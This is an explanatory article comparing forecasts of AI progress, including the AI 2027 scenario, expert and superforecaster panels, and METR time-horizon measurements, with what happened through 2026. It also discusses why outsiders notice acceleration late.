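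*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. The share of individual users who made at least one request for work that would take a person more than eight hours rose almost tenfold. OpenAI employed or paid the researchers, and some of the growth may come from people switching from other tools. The requests also reflect what users hoped an agent could do, which may be much more than it finished. Even inside OpenAI, agents working alone still failed at about two-thirds of tasks of four to eight hours in October.

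## Forecasts of AI progress checked against results

Naam also criticizes forecasts based on benchmarks, particularly AI 2027. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published this scenario in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Enough time has passed to compare its predictions and those of more cautious forecasters with what happened.

### Three ways to be wrong

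A forecast of exponential growth needs a starting level and a doubling time. An error in the starting level alone makes the forecast wrong by the same factor at every date, while an error in the doubling time makes it wrong by a growing factor. Suppose a quantity doubles every four months. One forecaster starts from half the true level, and another starts from the true level but assumes a doubling time of seven months. The table shows the factor by which each forecast is too low.

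| Months ahead | Starting level wrong | Growth rate wrong |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 12 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 24 | 2 | 5.9 |
| 36 | 2 | 14 |

Forecasters also predict how people will respond as AI improves, such as how much customers will pay for it or how much investors will think a company is worth. These predictions can fail even when the capability forecast is right, because people may notice the improvement earlier or later than expected.

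### The record

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, paid forecasters to predict scores on four benchmarks, including MATH (competition problems for high-school students) and MMLU (multiple-choice exams). Steinhardt's *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022) reports that progress on MATH was much faster than they predicted. His later review, *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), shows that the forecasters had thought such high scores very unlikely. Steinhardt and the experts he talked to had also expected less progress.

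The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record. It asked them to forecast scores on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, and the median expert predicted 14%. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 hits 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% in late 2025, a level the experts had not expected until 2030. The superforecasters' prediction for METR's 80% time horizon comes from gentic.news, and the AI 2027 figures come from AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

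| Forecast | Predicted | Result | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's forecasters, 2021 | MATH: 52% by June 2025 | 50% in June 2022, about 95% in September 2024 | growth rate too low |
| Steinhardt's forecasters, 2021 | MMLU: 57% by June 2022 | 68% | growth rate too low |
| Institute's experts | LiveCodeBench Pro Hard: 14%, and 33% only by 2030 | 33% in late 2025 | growth rate too low |
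| Institute's superforecasters | 80% horizon at end of 2026: 3.4 hours | almost 9 hours, on Naam's estimate | growth rate too low |
| Ajeya Cotra, January 2026 | 50% horizon at end of 2026: 24 hours | 12 hours in February, at least 16 in March | growth rate too low |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | SWE-bench Verified (coding): 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | growth rate too high |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | AI's boost to research in early 2025 | authors later lowered their estimate | starting level too high |
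| AI 2027, April 2025 | first $500 billion valuation in June 2025 | October 2025 | notice expected too early |
| AI 2027's timelines model | 80% horizon at end of 2026: three working weeks | almost 9 hours, on Naam's estimate | growth rate too high |
| Elon Musk, March 2024 | AI smarter than any one person in 2025 | did not happen | growth rate too high |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code within three to six months | did not happen in that time | notice expected too early |

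Steinhardt's forecasters knew that the best models scored about 7% on MATH, so they can't have been wrong about the starting level. Cotra, who now works at METR, knew that the best measured horizon was about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she explains that the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, and that she chose a median of 24 hours, above the trend, because progress might have sped up. Her 80th percentile was about 40 hours. METR could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours on that suite, so the outcome isn't known exactly, but after February the horizon had to double only once more in ten months to reach her median.

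Musk runs the AI company xAI, and Amodei runs its competitor Anthropic. Musk's prediction was vague, but it did not come true on any reasonable reading, since at the end of 2025 the best model METR had tested still failed half of programming tasks that take a skilled person five hours. Amodei's prediction was closer. It was wrong by months for programmers like Karpathy, who handed most of his coding to agents in December 2025, though many others changed more slowly.

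The table can't show which kind of error is more common, because people tend to remember and write about large misses. A survey with a fixed list of questions is fairer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that respondents' median forecasts were mostly close to the results a year later. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Some respondents had not extended the existing trend, and others wrongly expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might bring more scrutiny.

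Forecasts of AI's economic effects don't always err in the same direction as forecasts of its capability. An earlier review for Open Philanthropy found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and, to a lesser extent, overestimated economic indicators. In contrast, Cotra writes on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that her forecasts for 2025 were somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about AI revenue.

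### Grading AI 2027

A self-assessment of AI 2027 in early 2026 found that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the rise to superintelligence that the scenario places in 2027 would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. The assessment also expected slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

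The authors got 65% by averaging across categories of prediction. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of the 15 concern computing power, and the authors thought it should not count for nearly half of the grade. They chose the method that gave the lower figure, so there is little sign that they graded themselves generously.

OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. The prediction for AI's effect on research received one of the worst grades. The AI Futures Project says it set the early-2025 effect too high because METR had not yet published its trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down. Its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original figure for early 2025. In a reply on Second Thoughts, the project adds that the low grade mostly reflects this correction to the level, not slower growth,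 that revenue has since moved further ahead of the scenario, and that valuations have roughly caught up.

The scenario's forecast of time horizons looked accurate through 2025 but was far too high for 2026. During 2025, METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the authors' model. But that path was superexponential and reached about 120 hours, or three working weeks, by the end of 2026. METR measured a horizon of about one hour for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and reaching 120 hours from there would have required a doubling every 1.6 months. METR's latest estimate of the doubling time for the 50% horizon is 3.6 months.

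Naam estimates from benchmarks that OpenAI's models have an 80% horizon of almost nine hours. If that is right, the institute's superforecasters were too low by 1.4 doublings, and the AI 2027 model's forecast of the same horizon was too high by 3.7. Both errors are rough because Naam converted index scores to get the estimate, but it would have to be 13 times too low for the AI 2027 model to be correct.

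AI 2027 was never its authors' firm prediction for that year. Every forecast in Lifland and Jurkovic's accompanying *Timelines Forecast* (2025) gave superhuman coding a substantial chance of arriving by 2027, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* has the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Eli Lifland told AXRP in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline was close to the median of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when they began writing. Some of Kokotajlo's earlier predictions were too late. In 2021 he predicted that the US would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022.

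### How the dates moved in 2026

During 2025, AI 2027 moved its forecast dates later, closer to those of FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had thought the scenario too fast. In 2026, it moved them earlier. The forecasts use two milestones. An Automated Coder exists once a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists once a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

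| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2030s |
| Spring 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | about 1.5 years earlier than before |
| Before November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The spring figures come from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported only slightly earlier dates, with somewhat more confidence in them. Less than three months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic led to the largest revision of the year.

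Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take that assessment to mean that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This matches METR's figures, since the pace doubled, other causes would explain a 1.2-fold increase, and 2 divided by 1.2 is about 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%. They calculate that a 1.7-fold speed-up puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In that scenario, AI speeds up software research 1.9-fold by the end of 2026, but overall progress also depends on computing power. If software accounts for half of progress, the overall pace rises only 1.45-fold.

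To get a new date, the team kept only the simulated futures in its model that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median date of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The February date is fragile because it comes from a small and unusual share of the simulations. It gets later if the futures must also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May. If AI's true contribution in November was 1.3-fold, much of the reason for the revision disappears. The team published quickly and says it could not reach strong conclusions about why its model had been wrong.

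Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He also thinks they should have largely changed their views months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing faster progress.

### How a panel can expect general AI around 2050

In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported much later dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its median expert put AGI at 2050 and its median superforecaster at 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI by 2100, so the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 was roughly 40%.

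The definition of AGI used here also makes the forecast dates later. AI has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so one difficult occupation is enough to delay AGI. In late July, forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, expected "weakly general" AI in August 2028 but a more demanding version in October 2032.

Superforecasters can therefore expect rapid progress on a test and still think AGI is decades away. According to the institute's February summary, their median forecast is that AI will beat them on ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark, by 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that this summary is very different from the full report.

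How much faster benchmark progress should change a forecast of AGI in 2050 depends on the reasoning behind the forecast. Suppose one panelist thinks AGI requires 24 more doublings of the length of tasks AI can complete, and expects one doubling a year. If doublings actually take four months, the forecast should move from 2050 to 2034. Another panelist may expect AI to do well on benchmarks soon but think that reliable judgment in every profession will take decades. In that case, the forecast needn't move much.

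A median also does not show how much the panel disagrees. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* by Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in their forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard by 2030. The institute hopes to learn what the most accurate panelists believe about other questions, which could make the long-range forecasts more useful than a median.

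Some long-range questions may also resolve early. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. In November 2026 Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems. If the proof is accepted, it will have come 14 years before the deadline. That alone would not make the forecast wrong, because a 60% chance by 2040 includes some chance of a solution in 2026.

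### What the surprised specialists had expected

METR's staff had given mixed signals before the Anthropic assessment. Cotra abandoned her 24-hour forecast in March. Opus 4.6 had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and she no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks at the end of the year. In May, METR criticized Anthropic for overlooking how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. Neither statement is a forecast of Anthropic's pace. Mowshowitz reports second-hand on thezvi that METR's team did not expect substantial acceleration.

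Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published a fuller record of his forecasts. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) noted that the very fast progress he had seen reasons to expect, such as an eight-hour time horizon by August, had not happened. Several later models, starting with Opus 4.5 and the coding version of GPT-5.2, exceeded his expectations (Redwood Research, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*). Even so, he thought it very unlikely that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having its employees work four times as fast (Redwood Research, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*). He also gave only about a 6% chance to Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027, which is not yet due (Redwood Research, *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*).

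Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold for 2026, according to Mowshowitz. After METR's report, he said he had been seriously wrong (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). The size of his error is still disputed. Ord points out that Claude Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run, which tends to bring a one-off jump. Allowing for that jump lowers Anthropic's speed-up to about 1.4-fold. If AI caused 80% of that increase, its contribution was about 1.3-fold, the top of Greenblatt's range. Greenblatt's colleague Buck Shlegeris replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, so outsiders cannot settle the question from the scores alone.

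Tom Davidson, who studies whether AI could cause an intelligence explosion, writes in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realized and was improving faster. He changed his view less on whether progress would keep accelerating once AI does all the research. A doubled pace rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power for experiments would cancel the gains from extra labour, but the shortage could still matter later.

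### Why outsiders notice late

Most AI research happens inside companies, so outsiders struggle to tell how fast it is going, as Anthropic's McCandlish said in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat. Suppose a company finishes a better model every three months and releases each one two months later. Its best public model was finished between two and five months ago. For two months out of every three, the company has an unreleased model that is three months newer. If task length doubles every four months, the unreleased model can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the public one.

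A change of pace takes longer to see. If progress speeds up just after one model is finished, the first model to show it comes out five months later. One high score could be an outlier or a one-time jump, so outsiders need at least one more release, which comes after eight months. Anthropic's public scores left the same doubt about Mythos Preview, as Mowshowitz accepts, until METR added the unreleased models.

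Irregular releases can also make progress look too fast. Fable 5 scored almost five points more on Epoch's index than Opus 4.8, which had come out 12 days earlier. That is a rate of about 150 points a year, roughly ten times the industry trend. Anyone who forecasts from the latest two releases will overestimate growth after a jump like this and underestimate it during the quiet months that follow.

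Many people won't notice an improvement, even after its release, if the older model already did what they needed. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) describes a report that OpenAI's newer models made little difference to the average ChatGPT user, in a year when METR's time horizon had grown about fourfold. The gains were most visible in coding agents, which most journalists and policymakers did not use.
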